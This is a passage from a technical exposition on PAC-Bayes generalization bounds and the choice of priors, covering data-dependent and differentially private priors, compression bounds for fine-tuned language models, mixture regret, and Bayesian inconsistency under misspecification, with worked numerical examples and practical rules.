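where r₂ is the empirical risk on the n − n₁ examples. The prior can come from any training method, and ρ can still use all n examples. The cost is the smaller denominator. Ignoring the confidence term, spending half the data on the prior helps only if it cuts the divergence by more than half.

In practice the reduction is usually far larger. The table gives results from Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues for one of their training objectives. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training. Training the priors for MNIST left 30,000 images for the bound.

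| Data and network | Prior | Divergence per example | Test error at the prior's centre | Test error of the Gibbs predictor | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | Initial weights | 0.138 | 0.879 | 0.092 | 0.316 |
| MNIST, fully connected | Trained | 0.001 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.028 |
| MNIST, convolutional | Initial weights | 0.104 | 0.948 | 0.051 | 0.217 |
| MNIST, convolutional | Trained | 0.0001 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.016 |
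| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | Trained on 50% | 0.005 | 0.169 | 0.167 | 0.217 |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | Trained on 70% | 0.003 | 0.149 | 0.146 | 0.181 |

For the fully connected network, the trained prior lowered the bound by 0.288. A quarter of that came from a better predictor and three quarters from a smaller gap between the bound and the test error.

Dziugaite and colleagues ran a similar comparison with the same architecture. With the prior at the initial weights, the test error was 0.116 and the bound was 0.303, averaged over ten runs. With a prior trained on 70% of the images, the test error was 0.022 and the bound was 0.031. A preprint that led to the work of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had reported a bound of 0.023 with a prior at the initial weights. Dziugaite and colleagues could not reproduce that figure, and the 0.316 in the table is much closer to their result.

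On CIFAR-10, a 20-layer network trained this way had a test error of about 0.20 and a bound of about 0.23. Ordinary training of the same network gave an error of about 0.16, so the guarantee still came with some loss of accuracy.

These experiments train the network to have a small bound. Bounding the error of a network trained in the usual way is harder. To do this, Dziugaite and colleagues centred ρ on the weights found by stochastic gradient descent and trained the prior on the first examples the algorithm processed. Their best MNIST bound was about 0.11, compared with 0.46 for the best earlier result, which came from compressing the network. The bound was looser when they stopped at a lower training error, probably because the later steps move the weights in ways the prior does not predict.

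### Why a trained prior can beat the oracle prior

Dziugaite and colleagues prove that a prior trained on some of the data can do better than the oracle prior, even though the oracle prior is chosen with knowledge of the data distribution. The oracle prior has to cover the weights that every possible data set could produce, while a prior trained on the early examples only has to cover the changes that the remaining examples might make.

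Their example is a linear classifier trained on 100 examples, each with a few informative features and many noisy ones. The learner makes one pass through the data with a decreasing step size, so the noise in the first examples has a large effect on the final weights. The expected bound exceeds 1 with the oracle prior, but falls to about 0.15 when the prior uses the first 24 examples and the empirical risk is computed on the other 76.

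The shrinking steps are essential. If the learner treated all examples alike, the remaining examples would on average carry at least as much information per example about the final weights as the full data set does. Splitting the data would then never improve on the oracle prior in the linear bound, though it could still improve on any prior a user could compute.

### Priors that use all the data

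Splitting the data is wasteful when examples are scarce. One alternative is to let the prior depend on the whole data set, but only weakly. An algorithm is ε-differentially private if replacing one example changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most exp(ε). Dziugaite and Roy showed in 2018 that a prior chosen this way still gives a valid bound. In the general version by Rivasplata and colleagues, the user adds

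nε²/2 + ε√((n/2) ln(4/δ)) + ln 2

to the divergence. With 60,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this costs 7 nats at ε = 0.01, 337 at ε = 0.1 and about 30,000 at ε = 1. The last figure adds half a nat per example, which ruins the bound.

For losses between 0 and 1, a private prior can take the form

π_β(θ) ∝ π(θ) exp(−βn r(θ)),

where β sets how strongly it favours hypotheses that fit the data. Replacing one example changes the exponent by at most β, and the normalising constant by at most a factor of exp(β), so ε = 2β. At ε = 0.01, a hypothesis whose error rate is ten percentage points lower gains a factor of e³⁰ in prior density. That is a modest gain beside a divergence of thousands of nats.

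Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues report that the 2018 experiments on MNIST gave a bound of 0.21 for a network with a test error of 0.12. For a more accurate network, with an error of 0.06, the bound was 0.65. The sampling method also satisfies the privacy condition only in the limit of infinitely long training, and nobody had proved a guarantee for a finite run.

Rivasplata and colleagues also bound the risk directly for the prior π_β, without using the privacy result:

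E_ρ[R(θ)] ≤ E_ρ[r(θ)] + [KL(ρ‖π_β) + 2(1 + 2β√n) + ln((1 + √e)/δ)] / √n.

This bound has no logarithm of n, but it divides the divergence by √n instead of n. If the learner uses ρ = π_β, the divergence is zero, and with β = 1/√n and 60,000 examples the margin is 0.041, however many parameters the model has. With β = 1, the margin exceeds 4, so the bound gives no guarantee for a learner that fits its data closely.

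### Catoni's localised prior

A prior may also depend on the unknown source, as long as it does not depend on the sample. Catoni's localised prior replaces the empirical risk in π_β with the true risk:

π_R(θ) ∝ π(θ) exp(−βn R(θ)).

This prior is valid because R is a fixed function, even though nobody can compute it. McLatchie presents the prior as an approximation to the average posterior, which is the best prior.

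To use it, one has to bound its divergence from ρ. Written out,

KL(ρ‖π_R) = KL(ρ‖π) + βn E_ρ[R(θ)] + ln E_π[exp(−βn R(θ))].

The last two terms contain the unknown risk. Catoni showed that, with high probability, a divergence from a prior built on the empirical risk can replace the whole expression. This replacement makes the constants in the bound larger, and the prior must be flatter than the Gibbs posterior it is meant to predict.

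A localised prior narrows along with ρ, so the divergence avoids the (d/2) ln n growth that a fixed prior causes in a smooth model with d parameters. For log loss with a true model in the class, η = 1 and β = 1/2, the Gaussian approximation gives an average divergence from π_R of about 0.35d at any large n. With ten parameters and 10,000 examples, this is about 3.5 nats, compared with about 46 for the leading term under a fixed prior. Alquier writes that researchers overlooked localisation and later rediscovered it in the form of mutual information bounds.

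### Priors that favour short descriptions

The Gaussian priors above spread their mass over a continuous space of weights, so the user has to bound a randomised network. With a prior on compressed networks, the user can bound a single network instead. The user fixes a code before seeing the data and gives each network a prior probability of about 2 to the power of minus its code length in bits. A network that takes b bits then adds b ln 2 nats to the bound's divergence term, plus a small amount for marking where the code ends. Sanae Lotfi and colleagues developed bounds of this kind for neural networks in 2022 and applied them to language model pretraining in 2023.

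Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, extended these bounds to models trained by trial and error on problems whose answers a program can check. They trained a large update to the weights of Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with four billion parameters, then trained a much smaller update to imitate the result. The small update has 3,984 adjustable numbers, each rounded to one of five values, and takes between 3,426 and 7,987 bits, which is less than one kilobyte.

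The bound's complexity term depends on the final update but not on how the search found it. The four billion original weights add nothing to this term because they are part of the code fixed in advance. In effect, the prior is centred on the pretrained model.

Zhu's bounds are lower limits on accuracy, at 95% confidence. Across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, they are 6 to 11 percentage points below the measured accuracy of the small update and 9 to 51 points above that of the original model. Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy on 4,096 randomly chosen problems, with 64 answers to each. For the database task, scored with the training reward, they report a bound of 0.56; the tuned model scored 0.64 and the original scored 0.04.

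The accuracy that the bound guarantees depends heavily on the amount of training data. The mathematics update takes 7,726 bits, and with 456,285 training problems, its length lowers the guarantee by 8.6 points. The database update is slightly longer, but with 2.5 million problems, its length lowers the guarantee by only 3.7 points. Measuring accuracy on a sample of 4,096 problems lowers it by another 2.2 points in each case.

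The choice of code also affects the penalty. In programming, more than 80% of the adjustable numbers round to the same value near zero, which lets the code describe the full set in 3,426 bits. A code that used three bits for every number would need 12,036 bits, and the penalty would rise from 5.5 points to 10.2. With a standard update instead of the small one, the bounds were vacuous at every level of rounding.

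The proof requires the original model to be independent of the training problems, which is hard to check. The problem sets come largely from public collections that are older than the model, and if its pretraining included them, the prior depends on the training data.

Even a prompt can have a large KL term under a uniform prior. For a single prompt of 20 words from a vocabulary of 50,000, the KL divergence is 216 nats, and with 100 examples a square-root bound is above 1. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) therefore argues for more informative priors over prompts.

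Another approach measures a model's complexity by the features it uses, which are far fewer than its weights. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) bounds the log loss of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, at 14.8 bits with a calibration set of 200,000. The measured loss was 7.4 bits, and random guessing would give 15.6. With a calibration set of 32,000, the bound was 20.1 bits, which is worse than guessing.

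### Trying several priors

A user who is unsure which prior to choose can try several and report the smallest bound, as with the list of values for η. Before seeing the data, the user gives each candidate π_j a weight w_j, with the weights adding up to at most 1. The user then computes the bound for π_j with failure probability δw_j. These probabilities add up to at most δ, so by the union bound all the bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. The weight adds ln(1/w_j) to the divergence in the bound for π_j.

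Choosing among several priors usually loosens the bound only trivially. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues calculate that trying 42 million combinations of settings would add only ln(42,000,000)/30,000, or 0.0006, to the right-hand side of their bound. Zhu and colleagues use four bits to choose among ten levels of rounding. But the list of priors has to be complete before the user sees the data that enter the bound, because a prior added afterwards has no share of δ.

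### Is a trained prior just a held-out test?

If the prior is a network trained on half the data, the other half could serve as an ordinary test set, and in the MNIST results above the PAC-Bayes bound added very little beyond that. For both networks, the Gibbs predictor had the same test error as the centre of the trained prior, to three decimal places. Foong and colleagues also found that when ρ = π, a PAC-Bayes bound is at best as tight as the Chernoff test-set bound.

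A direct test would even have given tighter bounds. If the networks at the centre of the two trained priors made errors on the 30,000 remaining images at the same rate as on the test set, the Chernoff bound would certify error rates of about 0.022 and 0.012 with 95% confidence, compared with PAC-Bayes bounds of 0.028 and 0.016.

A PAC-Bayes bound lets ρ use all the data, whereas a held-out test certifies a predictor that never learned from the held-out data. This difference matters when data are scarce. Foong and colleagues point out that holding out data from a small data set makes the predictor worse, although the sharpest test-set bounds still gave better guarantees in their experiments.

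With more data the benefit is smaller, and the bound may not reflect it. For a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10 with half the data used for the prior, one training objective of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues lowered the test error from 0.252 at the prior's centre to 0.231, with a bound of 0.373. Testing the prior's centre on the other 25,000 images would have given a bound of about 0.26. The divergence created by the extra training raised the bound by far more than the lower error reduced it.

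Dziugaite and colleagues defend trained priors on other grounds. They agree that someone with extra data who only wants a tight error bound should train on most of it and hold out a small part. But they want to explain why a learning algorithm generalizes, and a held-out test only shows that a network does well on new data. A small divergence from a trained prior also shows that the early data largely determine the final weights. They found this kind of stability in their experiments, where a prior trained on at least 40% of the data predicted the final weights about as well as one also trained on fresh examples from the same source.

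This defence works for the later part of training, but it doesn't explain why the prior network does well, since the evidence for that is still its low error on data it has not seen. Bounds whose priors use no task data cover all of training, and on MNIST they are around 0.2 to 0.3 instead of 0.02. The language-model bounds are in between, because their priors use no task data if the independence assumption holds, but the bounds take the pretrained model as given.

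The same objection applies to compression. Zhu and colleagues show that the penalty for description length disappears on problems not used to choose the model. With 4,096 such problems and 64 answers to each, the margin would be 2.4 points, compared with 6 to 11 for their main bounds.

### Practical rules

- If you need only a number and have plenty of data, hold out a test set. A PAC-Bayes bound is more useful when holding out data would hurt the predictor, or when you want to know how much a model depends on its training data.
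- Train the prior on a substantial part of the data. On CIFAR-10, using 70% gave tighter bounds than using 50%, even though only 15,000 images were left for the bound. The best share varies, so put a few values on a list in advance and pay for the choice with a union bound.
- Regularise the prior. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues found that it overfitted easily without dropout, which switches off random units during training, whereas ρ did not overfit even after long training. *Learning PAC-Bayes Priors for Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2021) also found regularisation important in tests on six data sets, and suggests augmenting the data while training the prior.
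- Choose the prior's width from a grid. Dziugaite and colleagues tried values from 3 × 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻² for the variance, at a negligible cost. With a well-trained prior, a separate width for each weight would have made little or no difference.
- When fine-tuning a pretrained model, centre the prior on its original weights and keep the update small. Check first whether the pretraining data could have included your examples.
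- Report the divergence and the prior's own test error next to the bound. Without them, a reader cannot tell how much of a bound of 0.02 comes from the prior.

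## Choosing a prior for a mixture

A mixture's forecasts depend on its prior. Suppose the forecaster with three coins starts with probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 for the biases 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, instead of one third each. After the same ten tosses, the forecast probability of heads is 0.553 instead of 0.688. If the true bias is 0.8, the expected log loss on the next toss rises from 0.532 to 0.635.

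The forecaster can't switch to a better prior after the tosses, because regret includes the loss on forecasts already made. But a forecaster who is unsure which of several priors to use can mix them from the start. If prior π_j gets weight w_j, the combined mixture gives every sequence at least w_j times the probability it would have under π_j alone, so its total loss is at most ln(1/w_j) higher. With ten equally weighted priors, the extra loss is at most 2.3 nats, however long the sequence. In PAC-Bayes, a union bound over priors adds the same ln(1/w_j) to the complexity term.

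### The case for a nearly uniform prior

Feder and colleagues recommend a uniform or nearly uniform prior over the parameters. They use a mixture and bound its regret separately for each hypothesis that could be true. They reject two older criteria. The first is to choose the forecaster with the smallest worst-case regret, but for a class as large as a big neural network's, that regret is so large that the guarantee is vacuous even for hypotheses that are easy to learn. The second is to minimise average regret under an assumed prior, but they doubt that averaging over easy and hard hypotheses is a good criterion.

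They then need a reason to think that no other forecaster would do better. For this they use a theorem that Feder and Neri Merhav proved in 1996. Let Q be any other forecaster and γ any positive number. Then

KL(P_θⁿ‖Qⁿ) ≥ KL(P_θⁿ‖Mⁿ) − γ

for every θ outside a set whose prior mass is at most exp(−γ). So Q can beat the mixture by 10 nats or more only on a set of hypotheses with prior mass below 0.00005.

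The proof takes three steps. The probabilities that Q gives to all sequences add up to one. Multiply and divide each by M(xⁿ), then write the M(xⁿ) in front as the prior average of P_θ(xⁿ):

1 = Σ M(xⁿ) [Q(xⁿ)/M(xⁿ)] = E_π[E_θ[Q(xⁿ)/M(xⁿ)]],

where E_θ is the average over data from P_θ. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a ratio is at least the exponential of its average logarithm, and that average logarithm is a difference of two divergences. Hence

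1 ≥ E_π[exp(KL(P_θⁿ‖Mⁿ) − KL(P_θⁿ‖Qⁿ))].

Markov's inequality now bounds the prior mass of the hypotheses for which the exponent exceeds γ. The PAC-Bayes proof also combines Jensen's inequality with Markov's, but it applies Markov's to the draw of the data rather than to the draw of θ from the prior.

For example, suppose the prior on a coin's bias is uniform and Q always forecasts 0.8. Over 1,000 tosses, Q beats the mixture by at least 2 nats only if the true bias is within about 0.017 of 0.8. That interval has prior mass 0.035, which is below the theorem's upper bound of 0.135.

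The remaining premise is that many weight settings of a neural network compute the same function, and that simple functions have more such settings than complex ones. A uniform prior over weights therefore gives simple functions a large mass, so the mixture learns them with little regret.

### What "most" means

The theorem holds for every prior. For example, a mixture with nearly all its mass around a bias of 0.8 is also hard to beat for most hypotheses, when "most" is measured by that same prior. The theorem therefore supports using a mixture, but gives no reason to prefer a uniform one. Feder and colleagues correctly add that the exceptional set has negligible volume under a uniform prior, but volume in weight space does not measure how often the corresponding functions occur in the world.

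The functions that people want a network to learn may all lie in the exceptional set. Suppose the hypotheses near the truth have a prior mass of exp(−700), which would be large for a big network. The theorem is then consistent with another forecaster beating the mixture there by 700 nats, which is roughly the mixture's whole regret bound. It therefore rules out almost no improvement over the mixture for a single truth of small prior mass.

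Merhav and Feder (1998), in *Universal Prediction*, had already noted a related difficulty. When data have finitely many possible outcomes, as coin tosses do, the prior that minimises worst-case regret at a given n puts all its weight on a finite number of points. A claim about "most" hypotheses under that prior therefore doesn't cover the hypotheses between those points. They point out that there is often a smooth prior that does almost as well and avoids this particular problem.

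### Uniform over weights, uneven over functions

*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) proves the premise about networks for those that sort inputs into two classes and whose weights can take only Q different values, including zero. The paper assumes that a narrow network, the teacher, produced the labels, and counts how many weight settings of a much wider network compute exactly the same function as the teacher.

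A network with 20 inputs, two hidden layers of 1,000 units and one output has 1,023,001 weights and biases. Suppose each can take one of 16 values, and the teacher has 10 units in each hidden layer. The wide network reproduces the teacher if 10 units in each hidden layer copy the teacher's units and every weight from the other hidden units to those copies or to the output is zero. This fixes 11,221 parameters and leaves about a million others free to take any value. The teacher's function therefore has prior mass at least 16^(−11,221), so the penalty ln(1/π) is at most 31,111 nats. If every setting of the parameters computed a different function, the penalty would be 2.8 million nats.

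The labels contain no noise, so the mixture's total log loss is also at most 31,111 nats. Guessing fifty-fifty loses 0.693 nats per label, so this bound is lower than the loss from guessing after about 45,000 labels. A learner that had to determine all million parameters would need about four million labels.

The number of fixed parameters depends on how the network is parameterised. Buzaglo and colleagues also consider networks in which each hidden unit has an extra parameter that scales its input, as in common normalisation methods. Setting a surplus unit's scale and bias to zero makes its output zero, so the weights leaving it have no effect. The number of fixed parameters then falls to 4,312 and the penalty to 11,955 nats. The prior is uniform over the parameters in both networks, but the guaranteed prior mass of the same function differs by a factor of about exp(19,000).

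A coin shows the same effect with exact numbers. Write the bias as θ = (1 + u)/2, where u is uniform between −1 and 1, which is just a uniform prior on θ. Now replace u with a product of several weights, each uniform between −1 and 1. The set of possible coins stays the same. With 1,000 tosses and a tolerance of ε² = 0.0005, the bound on total regret from the mass of Θ0 is as follows:

| Weights multiplied together | Truth: fair coin | Truth: bias 0.8 |
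|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.95 | 4.18 |
| 2 | 2.46 | 4.85 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 10.0 |

A product is close to zero when any of its factors is, so the "deeper" coin is more likely to be nearly fair. Feder and colleagues give a matrix version of this example. A stack of linear layers can compute only what a single layer can, but a uniform prior over the stack favours matrices with only a few large eigenvalues.

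A prior is therefore uniform only relative to a particular choice of parameters. The architecture determines which functions the prior favors, so choosing an architecture fixes most of the prior.

### When the prior hardly matters, and when it is ruinous

For a fixed smooth model with few parameters, the prior makes little difference in the long run. Merhav and Feder call the choice "not crucial" for such classes, because any prior density that stays away from zero gives the same leading term, (k/2) ln n. They suggest choosing whichever prior makes the calculations easy, but warn that the choice can affect performance far more for more general classes.

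For the coin with bias 0.8, a uniform prior gives an expected regret of 2.95 nats after 1,000 tosses and 6.41 after a million. A prior with one tenth of the density around 0.8 adds ln 10, or 2.30 nats, to both figures. That is a 78% increase at 1,000 tosses and a 36% increase at a million, where the extra regret is about two millionths of a nat per toss.

The constant matters more when there are many parameters, because each one contributes to it. Doubling the range of every weight halves the prior density in every direction, which adds k ln 2 to the regret bound for k effective parameters. For k = 50, this is 35 nats, compared with 230 for the leading term at n = 10,000. In a large network, n may never be large enough for the leading term to dominate.

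A prior that excludes the truth is much worse. If the prior is uniform on biases from 0 to 0.5 and the true bias is 0.8, the mixture can at best settle on 0.5. It loses an extra 0.193 nats on every toss, and its regret after 1,000 tosses is about 199 nats.

A prior can make learning impossible even if it gives every function positive probability. The uniform prior over all functions from 19 inputs to 19 outputs does this, and its total log loss over the 19 inputs is 19 ln 19, or 55.9 nats, whichever function is true. Suppose instead that half of the prior mass is spread evenly over the 361 linear functions (with arithmetic modulo 19) and the other half evenly over all functions. If the true function is linear, the total loss is at most ln 722, or 6.6 nats. Otherwise, the loss is at most ln 2 nats more than under the uniform prior.

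### Equal regret or short descriptions

Jeffreys' prior has density proportional to √det J, where J is the Fisher information per outcome. In the classical formula for regret, the ½ ln det J term then cancels with the same term in the log prior density, so the regret is the same for every θ to this order. Jeffreys' prior also gives the same distribution over hypotheses in any smooth, one-to-one parametrisation, whereas a uniform prior depends on which parametrisation is chosen. For a coin, the density is proportional to 1/√(θ(1 − θ)), and after h heads in n tosses the forecast for heads is (h + ½)/(n + 1). The uniform prior on θ gives (h + 1)/(n + 2), a rule that goes back to Laplace.

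A prior can also assign mass by description length. In the table below, the description-length prior gives 1/4 to the fair coin, 1/8 each to the two-headed coin and the two-tailed coin, and spreads the remaining half uniformly. These probabilities correspond to code words of two, three, three and one bits. The table shows expected regret in nats after 1,000 tosses.

| True bias | Uniform | Jeffreys | Description length |
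|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.73 | 3.18 | 1.23 |
| 0.8 | 2.95 | 3.18 | 3.65 |
| 0.95 | 3.56 | 3.18 | 4.25 |
| 1 | 6.91 | 4.03 | 2.08 |

Jeffreys' prior equalises the regret except at the ends of the range, and Merhav and Feder note that it needs a slight modification to minimise the worst-case regret. The description-length prior's regret is 0.69 nats higher than the uniform prior's on ordinary coins and 1.5 to 4.8 nats lower on the special ones, so it is a good choice for anyone who expects special coins to be common.

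Feder and colleagues argue that regret should not be equal across hypotheses. Their case is strong for large networks, because equal regret over a huge class means high regret everywhere. Jeffreys' prior also works against the effect they rely on. Where changing the weights in some direction leaves the predictions unchanged, det J is zero, and so is the prior density. In a neural network, the weight settings where this happens often compute simple functions.

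According to *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021), the prior does not need to favour simple models, because Bayesian model comparison does so automatically. For example, a fair coin and the class of all biases under a uniform prior might each start with a probability of one half. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, the fair coin is 25 times as probable as the flexible class, because the class spread its prior probability over many biases that fit the data poorly. But if the prior within the flexible class were uniform from 0.45 to 0.55, the factor would be only 2.5. The automatic preference therefore depends on the prior within each class, which still has to be chosen.

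### No prior escapes "no free lunch"

Ebtekar and colleagues argue that no prior can be justified from complete ignorance. The "no free lunch" theorems show that every learner predicts unseen values no better than chance when its performance is averaged over all possible functions. A prior that improves predictions for some functions must therefore worsen them for others. In the example with 19 inputs, the three observations also fit a cubic function from another class of 361 functions. A prior favouring that class would do as well on the cubic as the linear prior does on straight lines.

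Past experience doesn't solve the problem, because inferring the next function from a series of fully solved earlier problems is itself a prediction problem. The same count applies, with whole functions in place of single values. Ebtekar and colleagues compare this with evolution. They describe creatures that each compute one function and survive a day only if they give the right answer to that day's input. If the first generation is a uniform sample of all functions, the survivors of the first three days do no better than chance on the fourth.

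Choosing a prior by simplicity requires a language in which to measure simplicity. Every prior favors short descriptions in some code, because a hypothesis with prior weight π can be given a code word of about log₂(1/π) bits. Even Solomonoff induction, which mixes over all computer programs and gives a program of b bits a weight of about 2^(−b), requires a choice of computer.

Ebtekar and colleagues propose to favour programs that are accessible, meaning short for someone who can already use all the information they possess. In their formal version, the computer has a store of background data, such as a snapshot of the web, that programs can read. Under such a prior, the regret relative to a predictor whose code takes 8,000 bits could be as high as 5,545 nats. If the store already contains that code and a 200-bit command can fetch it, this limit falls to 139 nats plus a constant.

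They prove that the regret of this mixture against any other predictor is at most the information that the predictor's code contains about the data beyond what is in the store, again up to a constant. They also prove that no short program is likely to create such information. So doing much better than the mixture requires knowing something about the data that is not in the store.

This guarantee concerns regret, so it doesn't ensure accurate predictions. If the world has no structure that an accessible program can exploit, the mixture and every realistic alternative will predict badly. The mixture is also impossible to compute. The argument supports priors that favor whatever existing tools can express briefly, but it does not show that uniform weights in a neural network come close to that ideal.

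### What random networks compute

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, measured the prior over functions by drawing 100 million random weight settings for a network with ten layers of 40 units. They recorded which function each setting computed on all 128 seven-bit strings, and scored each function's complexity by how poorly its list of 128 outputs compresses.

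Random weights gave a simple function exponentially more probability than a complex one. But the number of functions grows exponentially with complexity, and in a network with weights of standard deviation 1 the two effects roughly cancelled, so each level of complexity had about the same total probability. Feder and colleagues say a natural architecture should have this property.

The experiment also shows how much the prior over weights can matter. With tanh activation functions, raising the standard deviation of the weights from 1 to 8 weakened the preference for simple functions. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but this was no longer enough to offset the number of complex ones. Mingard and colleagues trained both networks to fit 64 of the 128 strings perfectly and tested them on the other 64. The network with the larger standard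 deviation made far more errors when the target function was simple, and both did poorly on very complex targets. A learner that chose uniformly among all functions fitting the training data performed at chance throughout.

A wider Gaussian is closer to a uniform prior over weights, so the advice to use a nearly uniform prior was bad for this network. With ReLU units, which leave positive inputs unchanged and set negative ones to zero, the width of the prior made hardly any difference.

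The theory concerns the Bayes posterior, but the networks in these tests learned by gradient descent. Mingard and colleagues combined their measured prior with an approximate likelihood, and the result predicted well how complex the trained networks' functions would be. This supports the Bayesian account on a problem small enough for the prior to be measured.

### Effective dimension

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, describes how quickly the prior mass near the truth shrinks when many settings compute the same function. The mixture's regret grows like

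λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n,

where λ is the learning coefficient and m is a whole number, the multiplicity. In a smooth model with d parameters and no redundancy, λ = d/2 and m = 1. In models with redundant parameters, λ can be much smaller, and 2λ plays the part of an effective dimension. A prior density that stays positive and finite changes neither number. In this sense the theory agrees with Feder and colleagues that the architecture matters more than the details of the prior.

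For the coins made from products of weights, the effective dimension can approach its limit slowly. When the truth is a fair coin, λ is ½ for any number of weights, so the limit is 1. But when the effective dimension is measured from the change in prior mass as the number of tosses rises from 1,000 to 100,000, it is 0.82 with two weights and 0.36 with five. The number of nonzero eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix, k, is no substitute for the effective dimension, because k = 0 when all the weights are zero, although the regret still grows without limit.

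For trained networks, researchers estimate λ by sampling weights near the solution with noisy gradient descent and measuring the average rise in loss. The estimate describes only the neighbourhood that the sampler explores. Weights elsewhere that compute the same function add to the prior mass and can only lower the regret bound.

### Does the prior matter less?

For smooth models with plenty of data, mixtures and PAC-Bayes both tolerate many priors. Feder and colleagues are right about this for mixtures, but they contrast their approach with PAC-Bayes, where they consider the prior crucial. Cutting the prior density near the truth to a tenth adds 2.3 nats to the mixture's regret, and cutting it to a tenth where ρ puts its mass adds the same amount to KL(ρ‖π).

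The argument about redundant weights also applies equally to PAC-Bayes and mixture bounds. Buzaglo and colleagues consider a learner that draws random networks until one fits all the training data. The divergence of this learner's distribution from the prior is at most ln(1/π), where π is the prior probability of the teacher's function. This is the same penalty as in the mixture bound. A standard PAC-Bayes bound then gives a guarantee with about the same number of examples, and Buzaglo and colleagues prove a slightly stronger guarantee that holds for a single sampled network.

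In large networks, the prior over functions largely determines the guarantee under either theory. Feder and colleagues show that a user may not have to design that prior by hand, because a good architecture already supplies it, though they say that tuning the prior over weights could increase the differences in mass between functions. In one respect the prior matters more for a mixture, since a poor choice worsens the predictions as well as loosening the guarantee.

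### Practical rules

- With few parameters and plenty of data, choose the prior that makes the mixture easiest to compute. Use Jeffreys' prior if the worst case matters most.
- Never give zero probability to something that could be true. Reserving 1% of the prior for a broad fallback costs 0.01 nats if the main prior is good and limits the extra cost to 4.6 nats relative to the fallback if it is not.
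- If you can't decide on a scale for the weights, mix several. Eight standard deviations with equal weights cost at most 2.1 nats in total, which is trivial next to the damage that a bad scale can do. In practice this means training networks at each scale and weighting their forecasts by the probability each scale gave to the data.
- Look at the prior over functions before training. Draw random weights, run the network on real inputs and check whether the outputs look anything like plausible answers. If nearly every draw looks like noise, reduce the scale or change the architecture.
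- Report the parametrisation along with the prior. "Uniform over the weights" describes different priors for a plain network and for one with scaling parameters.
- Double and halve the prior's scale and compare the forecasts. If they change noticeably, the data have not yet outweighed the prior, and the long-run formulas with (k/2) ln n are not a safe guide.

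## When the model is wrong or the loss is not log loss

A mixture's regret bound holds on every sequence of data, even when the model is wrong. Problems arise when someone uses the same posterior for a task with a different loss, such as classification under 0–1 loss.

A classifier outputs labels, so applying Bayes' rule to it requires a way to turn labels into probabilities. The usual way is to assume that the classifier is wrong with the same probability on every input, called the noise rate, and to put a prior on that rate too. At the best noise rate, a classifier that errs on a fraction q of n examples has a total log loss of nH(q), where

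H(q) = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q)

is the binary entropy. If the best classifier in the class has an error rate L* of 10%, H(L*) is 0.325, and in the long run the mixture's log loss per example is at most that.

Grünwald and Langford, in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, convert this into a limit on mistakes. When the mixture predicts the wrong label, it has given the right one a probability of at most one half, so its log loss is at least ln 2. The long-run fraction of mistakes is therefore at most 0.325/0.693, or 47%. This is a weak bound when 10% is achievable, and they construct a problem in which the mixture's error rate does rise much of the way from 10% to 47%.

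### A trap for the posterior

The construction has one good classifier and infinitely many bad ones. With error rates of 10% and 20%, it generates each example as follows:

1. Toss a fair coin to choose the label.
2. Make the example "hard" with probability 0.4 and "easy" otherwise.
3. Let the good classifier be wrong with probability 0.1, whether the example is hard or easy.
4. Let every bad classifier be right on easy examples. On hard ones, let each toss its own fair coin.

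Suppose the prior gives the good classifier a probability of one half and shares the rest among infinitely many bad ones, with the k-th getting a weight proportional to about 1/(k ln² k). About 400 of 1,000 examples will be hard, and a given bad classifier gets all of them right with probability 2⁻⁴⁰⁰, so one of roughly the first 2⁴⁰⁰ will fit the data perfectly. The negative log of its prior probability is about 290 nats. The good classifier makes about 100 errors, which give it a log loss of 325 nats. In a typical sample, the posterior therefore favours the bad classifier by more than 30 nats.

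More data do not help, because both quantities grow in proportion to n. New examples soon reveal the errors of the classifier the posterior currently favours, but by then another bad classifier, further down the list, fits everything seen so far. This happens whenever the bad classifiers' error rate is below H(L*)/(2 ln 2), which is 23% for L* = 10%. The excess error is largest at L* = 20%, where the posterior can favour classifiers with a 36% error rate.

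A vote weighted by the posterior fails too. Grünwald and Langford ensure this by making the bad classifiers wrong slightly more than half the time on hard examples, so the majority is usually wrong there.

The posterior can fail to settle on the good classifier even when that classifier's prior probability is arbitrarily close to one. This can happen because the model is misspecified, since no single classifier with a constant noise rate can express that some examples are easy and others hard. If the good classifier with a noise rate of 10% were the true model, a classical theorem would guarantee that the posterior settles on it. The failure also requires a very rich class, since with finitely many classifiers the posterior would eventually settle on the best one.

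### How bad hypotheses make a good mixture

The mixture has lower log loss in this trap than every hypothesis in the class. The good classifier's loss is 0.325 nats per example, and a bad one's is 0.500 at its best noise rate. A mixture of many perfectly fitting bad classifiers assigns the right label a probability close to 1 on easy examples, where they all agree, and assigns each label about 1/2 on hard examples, where they split. Its loss is about 0.4 × 0.693 = 0.277 nats per example. The mixture's probabilities distinguish easy examples from hard ones, which no single hypothesis can do, but its predictions on the hard ones are no better than chance.

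Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found the same effect in ordinary regression. In their simplest example, half the data points have inputs spread between −1 and 1 and outputs that are noise around zero. The other half lie at (0, 0). The model consists of polynomials of degree up to 50 with constant noise variance. The best choice is the constant zero, which has substantial prior probability, yet the posterior favours high-degree polynomials. In a version with independent inputs, the squared error was about three times the best achievable until there were about 100 examples.

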